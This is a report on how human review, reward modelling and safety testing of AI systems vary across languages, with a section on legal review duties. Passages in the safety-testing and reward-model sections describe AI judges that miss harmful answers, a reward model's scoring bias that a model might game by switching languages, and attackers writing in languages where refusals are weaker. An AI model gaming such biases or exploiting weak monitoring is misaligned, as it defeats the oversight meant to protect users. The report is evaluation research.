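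The table applies triage to the invented example, again with 100 hours per language.

| How reviewers choose texts | Residual error rate, A | Residual error rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.9% | 21.9% |
| Triage that doubles the share of faulty texts in the pile | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Perfect triage | 1.0% | 18.6% |

Modest triage removes more than half of language A's remaining errors. In language B, even perfect triage helps little because reviewers spend most of their time on repairs and run out of hours. Triage therefore tends to widen the gap between languages with good output and those with poor output, even if the software ranks output equally well in both.

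Triage also has diminishing returns. *NaijaHate* (2024) tested it on Nigerian Twitter, which had about 920,000 tweets a day. Sending moderators the top 1%, or 9,200 tweets a day, cut the reading needed to find the same amount of hate by a factor of 60 compared with random selection. This implies that the top 1% contained about 60% of the hate. Reaching 76% required sending ten times as many tweets.

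A moderator can remove a hateful tweet, but a wrong sentence in an AI-written patient leaflet has to be replaced with a correct one. However, an organisation can hold back the leaflet until someone has checked it, whereas people may see a tweet within minutes. Ranking texts by audience size makes sense for a leaflet that thousands of patients will receive but does little for chatbot answers that each have one reader.

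The ranking software may work differently across languages. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes tests of programs meant to spot false AI answers.

The detectors would be weak tools for choosing which answers to check first, even in English. They ranked one model's wrong answers about capital cities as more suspicious than its right ones about 71% of the time in English and 68% to 69% of the time in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Guessing would give 50%. For two other models, the figure was below 60% in every language.

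A single cut-off for all languages causes further trouble, and the direction depends on the score:

- *The system's own confidence.* *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) looks at systems that handle a request automatically if they are confident enough and otherwise pass it on. With one threshold, they passed on more requests in some languages, including some they had understood correctly. Speakers of those languages get less automation and may wait longer for a person.
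- *An AI judge's grade.* According to *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), which covers 23 languages, AI judges gave systematically higher scores in lower-resource languages. A shared pass mark would then send too few of the faulty outputs to reviewers.

Ranking outputs within each language avoids comparing scores that mean different things in different languages. To estimate how many errors the ranking misses, reviewers also need to read a random sample of the outputs that the software rates safe, as NVIDIA and AI4Bharat arranged for their translated test questions.

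The likeliest errors aren't always the best use of a reviewer's time. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking answers by:

review value = risk of error × ease of repair × harm ÷ review time

The researchers tested this on 720 answers to questions about finance and science, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 20% of the answers. Ranking by risk alone reached about 43 errors that the available evidence could correct, while ranking by review value reached about 102. Both methods reached almost the same number of wrong answers overall, but ranking by review value left unread every answer that overstated the scope of a finding, because those were hard to repair. The test involved no human reviewers, and the researchers set the ease of repair for each type of error in advance. If an organisation applied the formula across languages, it would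 prioritise texts in languages where repairs are quick, and language B's texts would tend to move down the queue.

### Four ways to divide the hours

Suppose the agency can move its 200 hours freely between the two languages, and reviewers again choose texts at random. The table compares four rules.

| Rule | Hours for A | Hours for B | Faulty texts, A | Faulty texts, B | Total faulty texts in use |
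|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hours | 100 | 100 | 2.9% | 21.9% | 2,475 |
| Equal coverage (30% of each) | 56 | 144 | 3.8% | 20.5% | 2,433 |
| As close as possible to equal residual error | 0 | 200 | 5.0% | 18.8% | 2,379 |
| Release only reviewed texts in B | 100 | 100 | 2.9% | 10% of the 2,069 released | 493 |

**Equal hours** is easy to plan and requires no knowledge of error or detection rates, which most organisations don't have for most languages. It also protects small languages, which might get no reviewer at all if hours were allocated by number of texts or users. But equal spending can still leave readers with unequal quality. In the example, a reader of language B is more than seven times as likely to get a faulty text.

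**Equal coverage** gives every text the same chance of a human reading, whatever its language, and an outsider can verify it from simple records. It also requires the organisation to spend 72% of its review hours on language B, where reading is slower and repairs take longer. Its weakness is that a reviewer who notices 20% of the errors counts as much as one who notices 80%, so the organisation could meet its target with inattentive reviewers.

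*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that when researchers divide a fixed sampling budget between groups, they should take larger samples from the groups with noisier data rather than sample all groups equally. For measuring error rates, the classic version of this rule would give language B about twice as large a sample as language A, because B's error rate of 25% takes more texts to estimate precisely than A's 5%.

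**Equal residual error** comes closest to what matters to patients, which is whether the leaflet is right rather than how long someone spent on it. In the example, it is also the most efficient of the three rules that release everything, because an hour of review corrects more errors in language B than in language A. But if reviewers in language B noticed only 30% of errors, an hour would correct 1.8 errors there and 2.1 in language A, so moving hours to language B would leave more faulty texts overall.

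The objection to equal residual error is the review time it requires. Even if language B gets all 200 hours, its error rate is still nearly four times the 5% that language A has without review. Matching that 5% would take the 835 hours calculated earlier, and more if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. An organisation could also narrow the gap by neglecting language A, which helps nobody. Setting a maximum error rate for every language would avoid that.

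Either target requires measurements in each language, and the AI system's accuracy is a poor substitute for them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

**Limiting use** means releasing only what reviewers can check, or keeping the AI system out of some tasks in that language. It leaves by far the fewest faulty texts in circulation. Eurac Research's *Greenland* describes what happened without such a limit on Greenlandic Wikipedia, where people who didn't speak the language filled much of the site with machine translations containing grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd claims. Outsiders could not tell, because the pages looked plausibly Greenlandic. Wikipedia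 can be one of the largest collections of text in a small language, so developers may train future systems on these errors, making translations even worse.

The cost falls on speakers. In the example, the agency withholds 7,931 texts in language B, and about 5,950 of them were correct. If people would otherwise have nothing to read, withholding unreviewed texts is right only when:

harm of a faulty text ÷ benefit of a correct text > (1 − p) ÷ p

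For language B the right-hand side is 3, so withholding unreviewed text is right only if a faulty text does more than three times as much harm as a correct one does good. At the Seattle hospital's rates of serious errors, the threshold is about 13 for Spanish and 0.09 for Somali. Withholding the unreviewed Somali translations would be right even if a serious error did only a tenth as much harm as a correct section did good. The decision is much less clear for Spanish. The calculation changes if people have another option, because a family that can phone an interpreter loses less without the translation than one left with a leaflet in English.

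Speakers of low-resource languages already use AI less. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, estimated that 9.9% of working-age people used it in countries where the main language is low-resource, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age removed most of that gap, leaving 2.1 percentage points, or about a fifth of current use in the low-resource group. The estimate is uncertain because two of the four statistical methods gave ranges that included zero. It also measures how many people use AI, not what non-users lose. Still, it gives some reason to think that poor language support keeps people from tools they would otherwise use, and an outright restriction would add to that.

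Restricting unreviewed translations also works only if people don't get around the restriction. A parent who gets no Somali leaflet can paste the English one into a free chatbot, and nobody will review the result. A hospital could reduce that risk by withholding only texts where a mistake is dangerous, such as dosages and warning signs, and spending its Somali reviewer's hours on those. It could release directions to the clinic and opening times unreviewed, labelled as machine translations.

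## Human feedback and safety testing across languages

Before releasing a model, AI developers also need people to judge its answers, first to train it and then to test whether it is safe. A mistake at this stage can affect every answer the model later writes in a language, so the number of judges and their reliability both matter.

### How human choices train a model

In the usual method of training on human feedback, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then trains the main model to write answers that score highly. The reward model learns scores that fit this formula:

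probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An answer that scores two points more than its rival should win about 88% of the time.

The person doesn't have to correct either answer but must read both closely enough to compare them. The formula has no term for language, so a hurried choice in Igbo counts as much as a careful one in English. If Igbo speakers disagree more often about which answer is better, the reward model learns from noisier data. Anyone who plans to buy the same number of comparisons in every language for the same price is also assuming that they are equally easy to get.

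Public collections of these choices are mostly in a few languages. *mR3* (2025) describes two that its researchers used for training. One holds about 140,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can compare AI answers. The votes cover 126 languages, but 52% are in English, 10% in Polish, 7% in Russian and 5% in Chinese. The other languages average about 300 votes each, and the smallest must have far fewer. The high share of Polish shows that the mix depends partly on who visits the site, not only on how many people speak each language. The other collection, HelpSteer3-Preference, has about 40,000 comparisons in 13 languages.

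### Whether English judgments carry over

Developers can avoid collecting preferences in every language if a reward model trained on English preferences also works in other languages. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) reports that reusing a reward model this way helped in both summarising and open-ended conversation, with no preference data in the target language.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, machine-translated 86,000 English comparisons into four languages and trained separate reward models on the English originals and on each translation. They tested how often each reward model picked the better of two answers, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows the results for reward models built on Llama-3.2-3B, a small multilingual model. The last two columns give the advantage of English training in percentage points.

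| Test language | Accuracy, trained on translated data | Accuracy, trained on English data | Advantage in chat | Advantage in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | +7.2 | +6.9 |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | +7.6 | +9.4 |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | +0.2 | +12.9 |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | −14.0 | +26.7 |

English training did better on average in all four languages, and again with a second base model. When the researchers used the reward models to train a larger model, English judgments gave results at least as good as translated ones in every language. But the Chinese average combines a large loss in ordinary conversation with an even larger gain in reasoning, which is mostly mathematics and programming.

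All the training data came from the same English comparisons, so the experiment doesn't compare English judges with Korean or Chinese ones. The "Korean" reward model learned from those same judgments, paired with machine-translated answers, and translation may have damaged the mathematics and code in particular. The test questions were also translated. Neither the training nor the test could show whether Korean readers prefer a different kind of answer.

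Even when transfer succeeds, accuracy is lower than in English. Hong and colleagues tested four existing systems, which picked the better answer 87% to 90% of the time in English, 79% to 83% in Spanish and 70% to 74% in Chinese. Transfer looks weaker still in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), where reward models trained on English forum votes were right 57% to 68% of the time on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations. Forum votes are a rough guide to quality, so some of that shortfall is probably unrelated to language.

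### A bias that comparisons can't reveal

Testing whether a reward model picks the better of two answers can also miss errors. Suppose the model adds three points to every Ukrainian answer. The extra points cancel out when it compares two of them, so its accuracy doesn't change. Training on same-language pairs can't correct the error either, because the training formula uses only the difference between the two scores.

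*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* shows that real reward models have this kind of bias. The researchers scored the same professionally translated answers in 23 languages and set one pass mark for all of them. One reward model passed 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, even though its accuracy at picking the better answer to safety questions was high in both languages (93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian). For the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", the worse answer scored −4.51 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed.

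The bias matters when a developer uses scores to filter out harmful answers. It could also affect training, since a model might learn to switch languages for a higher score. Separate pass marks for each language would help, but the software would then have to identify the language correctly. When the researchers put Hindi requests inside English wording, a standard tool labelled 44% of them as English. Applying the lower English pass mark to the mislabelled cases raised their pass rate from 50% to 75%.

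In the study, models tended to give higher scores when they were less certain, but this explained only part of the difference between languages. A small set of human ratings in each language could show where the pass mark should be, and collecting it would take much less work than collecting thousands of new comparisons.

### The ten-language safety test

Before releasing a model, developers and outside testers send it requests that it should refuse or handle carefully, then grade the answers. To compare languages, they often translate a set of English requests and use the same grading instructions for every language. The percentages judged harmful are comparable only if graders in each language are equally good at recognising harmful answers.

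A network of government AI safety institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Singapore led the exercise, working with Japan and the UK, and the network published a summary in February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes translated more than 6,000 requests covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. An AI judge graded the models' answers, and people at the institutes then graded them too.

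The table shows the six languages in which people and the judge disagreed on more than 5% of answers.

| Language | Who graded | Disagreement with the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Japan | 18.9% |
| Telugu | Canada, one person | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | Australia | 10.6% |
| Farsi | Canada, one person | 8.9% |
| French | France | 8.3% |
| Korean | South Korea, four people | 6.7% |

The other four languages were English, Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili. Disagreement didn't simply follow the amount of data in a language, since Japanese has plenty and Kiswahili has little. The figures may also mix two kinds of disagreement. The French graders disagreed with the judge about whether an answer was acceptable in only 3% of cases, but in two of the three sets of requests they disagreed about whether it was a refusal in 8% of cases.

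In Japanese, people marked 111 of 800 answers to one set of requests as unacceptable, and the judge flagged only 52 of those (47%). For one of the two models, relying on the judge would have lowered the apparent failure rate from 20% to 10%. The share of acceptable answers in other languages was generally within 10 to 15 percentage points of the share in English, so a grading error of this size could easily hide a real difference between languages or create a false one.

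Many of the missed answers began with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge also overlooked Farsi refusals that didn't come at the beginning of the answer. Refusals in Farsi often start with an explanation because a blunt "no" can sound rude.

The human grades also have weaknesses. The four Korean graders often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Telugu and Farsi each had only one grader, so nobody could measure disagreement between graders. Graders could also see the judge's verdict. They never overturned an "unacceptable" verdict in the 800 Japanese answers, which could mean that those verdicts were all correct or that seeing them influenced the graders. The low disagreement in Kiswahili is ambiguous for the same reason.

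### What the institutes said about the effort

*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, doesn't report the hours spent on each language, but it describes where the work was harder. It acknowledges that some languages had few graders and little cross-checking. The Canadian team wrote that machine translation into Cantonese needed "massive post-editing efforts" because the software kept confusing it with Mandarin.

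Models also often answered in the wrong language. One replied to Cantonese requests entirely in English half the time, and another replied in English to more than 75% of the Telugu requests. A grader therefore had to read both languages, and much of the Telugu result reflects how the model behaves in English. Other Telugu answers were so garbled or irrelevant that the grader marked them harmless, which makes a model look safer in a language it handles poorly.

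Translation could also change what a request tested. One English request was to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used "menyalin" ("copy"), which sounds innocent. Even if a grader assesses the Malay answer correctly, comparing it with the English one can be misleading.

### A later round with AI agents

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later round, whose results the network first published in July 2025. This round tested AI agents in English and eight other languages, dropping Cantonese and Malay and adding Hindi. Each agent received 156 tasks per language, some of which asked it to commit fraud or could lead it to leak private information. Graders had to follow everything the agent did, because an agent might begin a harmful task before refusing to finish it.

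Disagreement between people and the AI judges was much higher this time, ranging from 15% to 36% for one judge and from 23% to 41% for the other. It was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In most languages the judges were more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin.

Much of the increase in disagreement probably came from the tasks being harder to grade. But the organisers had also moved the AI judges' verdicts out of the main grading sheet to avoid influencing the human graders, so some of the disagreement may have existed in the earlier round without showing up. Kiswahili went from at most 5% disagreement to one of the highest rates, so its earlier figure was poor evidence that AI judges work well in the language.

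This round required translating about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated software tools. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, which made the tool fail. English had no such errors, and its grades were also checked more. Australia, Japan and South Korea all checked Singapore's English grades, while for other languages, institutes graded the ones they knew. English may get the most extra checking even though it needs it least, because an international team can easily find several people who read it. There appears to have been no later multilingual round.

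### Safety tests by researchers and developers

Larger tests rely even more on AI judges. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 combinations of models and settings with harmful requests in ten languages. GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million answers.

Two of the researchers labelled 300 answers, 30 per language, to check the AI judge's grades. Native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the team used Google Translate for the other non-English languages. Overall, the human labels matched the judge's on whether an answer was safe 93% to 97% of the time. But 30 answers are too few to measure agreement precisely in any one language. If people agreed with the judge on 28 of them, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 98%. Translation might also have hidden the detail that made a Swahili or Javanese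 answer dangerous.

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model gave unsafe answers most often in English, so models are not always less safe in low-resource languages. xAI's Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English requests and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Failure to understand the Bengali explained very little of this difference. OpenAI's GPT models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. A tester therefore can't tell which language a model is least safe in without testing several.

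An attacker can choose which language to use. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in English but only 80% in another language, the attacker can write in that language and translate the answer. Allocating testing hours in proportion to each language's number of users would leave the languages with the fewest users almost untested, even though an attacker needs only one language in which the model complies.

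The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers set up to work on safety, reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that developers rarely do safety training outside English, and then only in a few high-resource languages. Most multilingual safety tests cover only 10 to 20 languages. Tests of whether a model will help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are especially concentrated in English.

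These tests need graders who know both the language and the science. Export rules may prevent some of them from seeing the material, and a careless translator could leak instructions for a weapon. A Kiswahili speaker who grades privacy questions well may therefore be unable to work on a biological weapons test. The Forum suggests safety testing a few priority languages in full and the rest to a minimum level, with broader coverage for attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

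It also recommends reporting results by language, along with how much the graders disagreed. The system cards that developers publish with new models would be a natural place for this. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 lists multilingual work among the capabilities it tested. A capability test can show that a model writes good Hindi, but not whether it refuses dangerous requests in Hindi or whether a Hindi speaker checked the grades.

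### What scalable oversight assumes about the judge

As AI systems become more capable, their work will become harder for people to judge, even in English. Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people supervise stronger systems despite the limits of human judgment. For example, one AI system might point out flaws in another's answer, or two systems might argue for opposite answers while a person decides which answer is right.

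These methods assume that, with such help, the person can usually recognise the better answer at an affordable cost. Descriptions of "the human judge" seldom specify a language, which amounts to assuming that judges are equally accurate and equally easy to hire in every language.

Small differences in judges' accuracy can greatly increase the time needed to check AI output. Suppose an English-speaking judge picks the right side of a debate 80% of the time, while judges in another language are right 65% of the time. If the second group decides by majority vote and their mistakes are independent, it takes seven of them to reach 80%. If each also needs twice as long to read the debate, the decision takes 14 times as much working time. If the judges share the same misunderstanding, the group would need even more people, or might never reach 80%. And if misleading arguments push each judge's accuracy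 below 50%, adding judges makes the majority less accurate.

The AI help may also be weaker in a low-resource language. Even if the human judge is fluent in Yoruba, an AI critic that writes Yoruba badly could miss a flaw or explain it so poorly that the judge ignores it. Rathi and colleagues also found that people respond differently to confident wording in different languages, so a debate that works in English might mislead judges in Japanese.

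### Doing the oversight in English

One answer to this problem is to supervise AI systems in English and rely on their learning to carry over to other languages. This is most convincing for work whose correctness doesn't depend on language. A program runs or fails regardless of the user's language, and Hong and colleagues saw their largest gains in reasoning from English training. Good behaviour can carry over too, since many of the models Zhang and colleagues tested were at least as safe in other languages as in English.

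The case for using English-speaking judges is weaker for advice that depends on local law or customs. In the ten-language exercise, one request about copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* was meant to test respect for copyright. The Cantonese answers were graded for readers in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016, so copying the poem was legal and the request no longer worked as a test. An English-speaking judge applying another country's rules could penalise a correct answer.

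In another version of this idea, described in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025), a model translates each answer into English and an English reward model scores the translation. This should avoid giving Ukrainian answers extra points just for being in Ukrainian. But the score then depends on the translation, which can hide an error, as with the two meanings of "discharge", or introduce one.

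An experiment could test how well English oversight works for other languages. Native speakers would write requests in their own language, and a model would produce two answers to each. Two native speakers would independently choose the better answer, while English speakers judged translations and an English-trained reward model scored the originals. English oversight would be good enough for a given kind of request if the English methods agreed with the native speakers about as often as the native speakers agreed with each other. If the English methods did much worse on law or health than on mathematics, developers would know where to spend money on native judges. A safety version of the experiment should use attacks written by native speakers, because a set translated from English can leave out local attacks.

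### Waiting for better models

Another answer, which has some support, is that the gap will shrink as models improve. *CroCo* (2026) reports that newer reward models beat earlier ones at picking the better response in a test covering 23 languages. The joint exercise used models from 2024, and a current model would probably write much better Telugu.

But better comparisons don't necessarily remove the bias in scores. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* also tested two newer AI judges. With one pass mark for all languages, the share of answers that passed still differed between languages by 14 to 20 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini and 30 to 33 for Qwen3-32B. Neither is among the strongest models now, so the best current judges may have much less bias.

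Whether the gap shrinks also depends on whether one measures it as a difference or a ratio. If errors fall from 4% to 1% in English and from 20% to 5% in another language, the difference drops from 16 points to 4, but speakers of the other language still get five times as many errors. Lower error rates may not reduce the human work of checking, because testing an AI judge takes more human labels when errors are rare, and the remaining errors may be harder to notice.

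The two joint exercises can't show a trend because they used different tasks, models and judges. A better test would have at least two native speakers independently grade a fixed, private set of answers in each language, then run every new AI judge on the same set. If the AI judges disagreed with the native speakers no more than the speakers disagreed with each other, in Telugu as well as in English, better models would have closed the gap in judging those answers. Native speakers would still have to grade some new answers from each generation of models.

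## Legal duties of human review and the languages they cover

Organisations mostly decide how much checking each language gets, but some laws limit that choice. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. A US health rule requires a translator to review certain machine translations. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how well their moderation works in each language.

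| | AI Act | US health rule (Section 1557) | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must review | People chosen by the organisation that uses the system | A qualified human translator | Platforms decide for most posts, but qualified staff must supervise decisions on users' complaints |
| Competence | "Necessary competence, training and authority" | Demonstrated proficiency in English and the other language | Platforms must describe their moderators' qualifications and language skills |
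| Language | Not mentioned | The same duty for every language | Separate figures for the 24 official EU languages |
| Applies in December 2026 | Not yet | Yes | Yes |

### Human oversight under the AI Act

An AI system counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, education and asylum decisions, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. *Article 14* of the Act requires the provider to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the human tendency to rely too much on that output, and override or stop the system. *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

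Neither article mentions language. A regulator could reasonably read a language requirement into both, since someone who doesn't know Latvian can't correctly interpret a Latvian answer. But Article 14 refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available", and a company might argue that machine translation is one of them.

An overseer who relies on an English translation would provide weak protection. If an AI system that scores job applicants misreads an answer in Latvian, and the translation contains the same misreading, the overseer will see nothing wrong.

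Oversight must also be "commensurate with the risks", which could mean more review in languages where the system makes more mistakes. The Act doesn't specify how much more, and Article 26 lets organisations arrange their own resources. The Act sets a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. A similar rule for text would require at least two reviewers for each language, and Meta had only one for Maltese in early 2025.

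These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes, but the EU amended the Act in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the burden on companies partly to delays in preparing technical standards. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which lists the changes, shows none to Articles 14 and 26 themselves.

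The delay leaves time for the standards to address language. A company that follows the published standards will be legally presumed to have complied with the Act, so a standard that defined competence to include the ability to read the system's output would give companies a strong reason to choose reviewers who can read it.

### Review by a qualified translator in US health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination, including by national origin, in health programmes that receive federal money. Its translation rule, which appears in the eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, is much more specific than the AI Act. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these cases:

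- the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language

Discharge instructions will usually meet at least one of these conditions. An employee's own claim to be proficient isn't enough for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*. A hospital therefore can't simply ask a Somali-speaking receptionist to check a leaflet.

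The translation rule is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the regulation that contains it, but only where they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. The translation rule isn't among the affected provisions listed in the notice in the Federal Register (2026).

A related protection weakened in July 2026, when HHS (2026) announced the end of "disparate-impact" liability under its rules for Title VI, a separate civil rights law. A policy has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than others even though its terms are the same for everyone. Patients may now find it harder to use Title VI against a hospital that applies the same review policy to every language but produces Somali leaflets that are far less reliable than its Spanish ones.

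### The same duty with different costs and delays

Slator reported that HHS, in an earlier version of the rule, acknowledged the risk of "highly unreliable translations for certain languages" but required the same review for every language.

Studies of discharge instructions confirm that machine translation quality varies by language, though not always with the amount of data available. Gotkine (2024), in *Machine Translations Similar to Professionals for Spanish, Portuguese Discharge Instructions*, reports that machine translations of 20 standard instructions for children's conditions were about as good as professional ones in Spanish and Portuguese but had considerable shortcomings in Haitian Creole. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate translated at least 90% of sentences correctly in Spanish and Chinese but did worse in Russian, which has plenty of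 digital text. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, hospital translators found no harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's Albanian, Portuguese or Vietnamese translations.

The table gives a rough estimate of how long the review takes for the 34 leaflets (148 sections) from Seattle Children's Hospital. It uses the serious error rates that Martos and colleagues measured, and assumes that a translator needs one minute to read a section and three more to repair a faulty one, and notices 80% of errors. The two times and the 80% are invented.

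| | Spanish | Somali |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sections before review | 7% | 92% |
| Review time, all 34 leaflets | 2.9 hours | 7.9 hours |
| Review time, average leaflet | 5 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Faulty sections after review | 1.4% | 18.4% |

The hospital would meet the review requirement in both languages because the rule doesn't set a maximum error rate, but Somali readers would get 13 times as many faulty sections. The Somali leaflets would be slightly worse than the professional translations in Seattle, which had serious errors in 13% of sections.

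For a patient about to go home, the nine extra minutes of work on a leaflet matter less than the wait for a translator. Martos and colleagues write that professional translations may arrive within 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances but more often take several days. They don't give separate times for each language, but a hospital that employs Spanish translators and sends Somali texts to an agency would probably wait longer for Somali.

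The rule requires language help to be "accurate and timely" but sets no deadline for the review. According to McDermott Will & Emery, HHS wants it done "as soon as practicable". That may give hospitals some leeway, but a delayed correction can arrive after a parent has already given the wrong dose.

When translators aren't available in time, staff may turn to unreviewed machine translation. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) notes that many hospitals had no way of getting written translations, so emergency staff used Google Translate. Many patients get no translation at all. The emergency department study of Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese cites research in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received their discharge instructions in that language.

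Correcting an AI draft instead of translating from scratch might shorten the wait. *Evaluating human in the loop strategies* (2025) compared corrected drafts with professional translations and uncorrected ChatGPT-4o output in Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, Chinese, Somali and Spanish. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the translations, and ChatGPT-4o's performance relative to the professionals varied. Timing the translators in a comparison like this would show how long the legally required review takes in each language.

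### What platforms must report under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act mostly leaves platforms to decide who reviews a post, but it requires them to publish figures about their moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and, according to the European Commission, include their moderation teams' qualifications and linguistic expertise. They must also report indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy in each official EU language. The reporting template covers 24 languages, so a platform doesn't have to give figures for Arabic or Somali, even if many of its EU users write in them.

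The first transparency reports in the EU's standard format covered the second half of 2025. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) said the format would make platforms easier to compare.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, May 2026) audited the transparency reports of eight large social media platforms. The table shows how each platform broke down its figures for automated moderation, followed by its overall results.

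| Platform | Breakdown | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 24 languages | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 24 languages | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| X | 7 languages | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| TikTok | By country | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Snapchat | By country | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| YouTube, users' content | By country | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.0015 |
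| Pinterest | None | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Only four platforms gave figures by language, and only Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, covered all 24 languages. The number of platforms may be three, because Trujillo and colleagues elsewhere describe LinkedIn's figures as a breakdown by country.

Country figures are a poor substitute for language figures. Posts from Belgium may be in Dutch, French or German, and figures for Ireland will mostly reflect English. Snapchat said that it doesn't generally track the language of posts. Without that information, it can't easily tell whether its software works worse in some languages.

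Clerical mistakes can also leave a language out of comparisons. In its file on moderators, TikTok used country codes for seven languages, such as "ie" (Ireland) instead of "ga" (Irish). A program that compares platforms could miss those rows.

### How accuracy can be 1.00 when recall is 0.52

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that the software got right, including decisions to leave harmless posts alone. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that it caught, so it is the software's detection rate. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really broke the rules. Suppose that 1,000 posts out of a million break the rules, and the software has Facebook's recall and precision:

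| | Break the rules | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags | 520 | 22 |
| Software leaves alone | 480 | 998,978 |

Recall is 520 ÷ 1,000, or 0.52. Precision is 520 ÷ 542, or 0.96. Accuracy is (520 + 998,978) ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.9995, which rounds to 1.00. The software misses nearly half the rule-breaking posts, but those misses hardly affect accuracy because almost all the posts are harmless.

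Accuracy can hide differences between languages in the same way. Suppose the software catches 90% of the 1,000 rule-breaking posts in one language and 10% in another, and never flags a harmless post. Its accuracy would be 0.9999 in the first language and 0.9991 in the second, and a platform could round both to 1.00. Readers need recall for each language, which the template also requires.

However, recall is hard to measure in a small language. When one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a reviewer has to read a random sample of about 62,000 posts to find the 62 or so rule-breaking ones needed for a reasonable estimate. At 100 posts an hour, this would take a single Maltese-language reviewer more than three months. Sampling suspicious posts more heavily would save some of that time.

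The published figures also need careful reading because platforms calculate them themselves. YouTube's recall was 0.0015 for users' content and 0.9996 for advertisements, a gap so large that the two figures may not measure the same thing. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled no decisions in the EU's public database as fully automated. Platforms published another round of reports in August 2026, so they may have fixed some of these problems since the audit.

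### Uniform duties and duties that depend on supply

A uniform duty of human review gives a Somali speaker the same legal protection as a Spanish speaker. It is also fairly easy to enforce, since an inspector only has to check whether a qualified person reviewed the text. The main risk is that companies will drop languages in which compliance costs too much per user. For example, testing an AI judge can take 40 hours of human work per language, which is nearly five minutes per user in a language with 500 users but about 0.3 seconds in one with 500,000.

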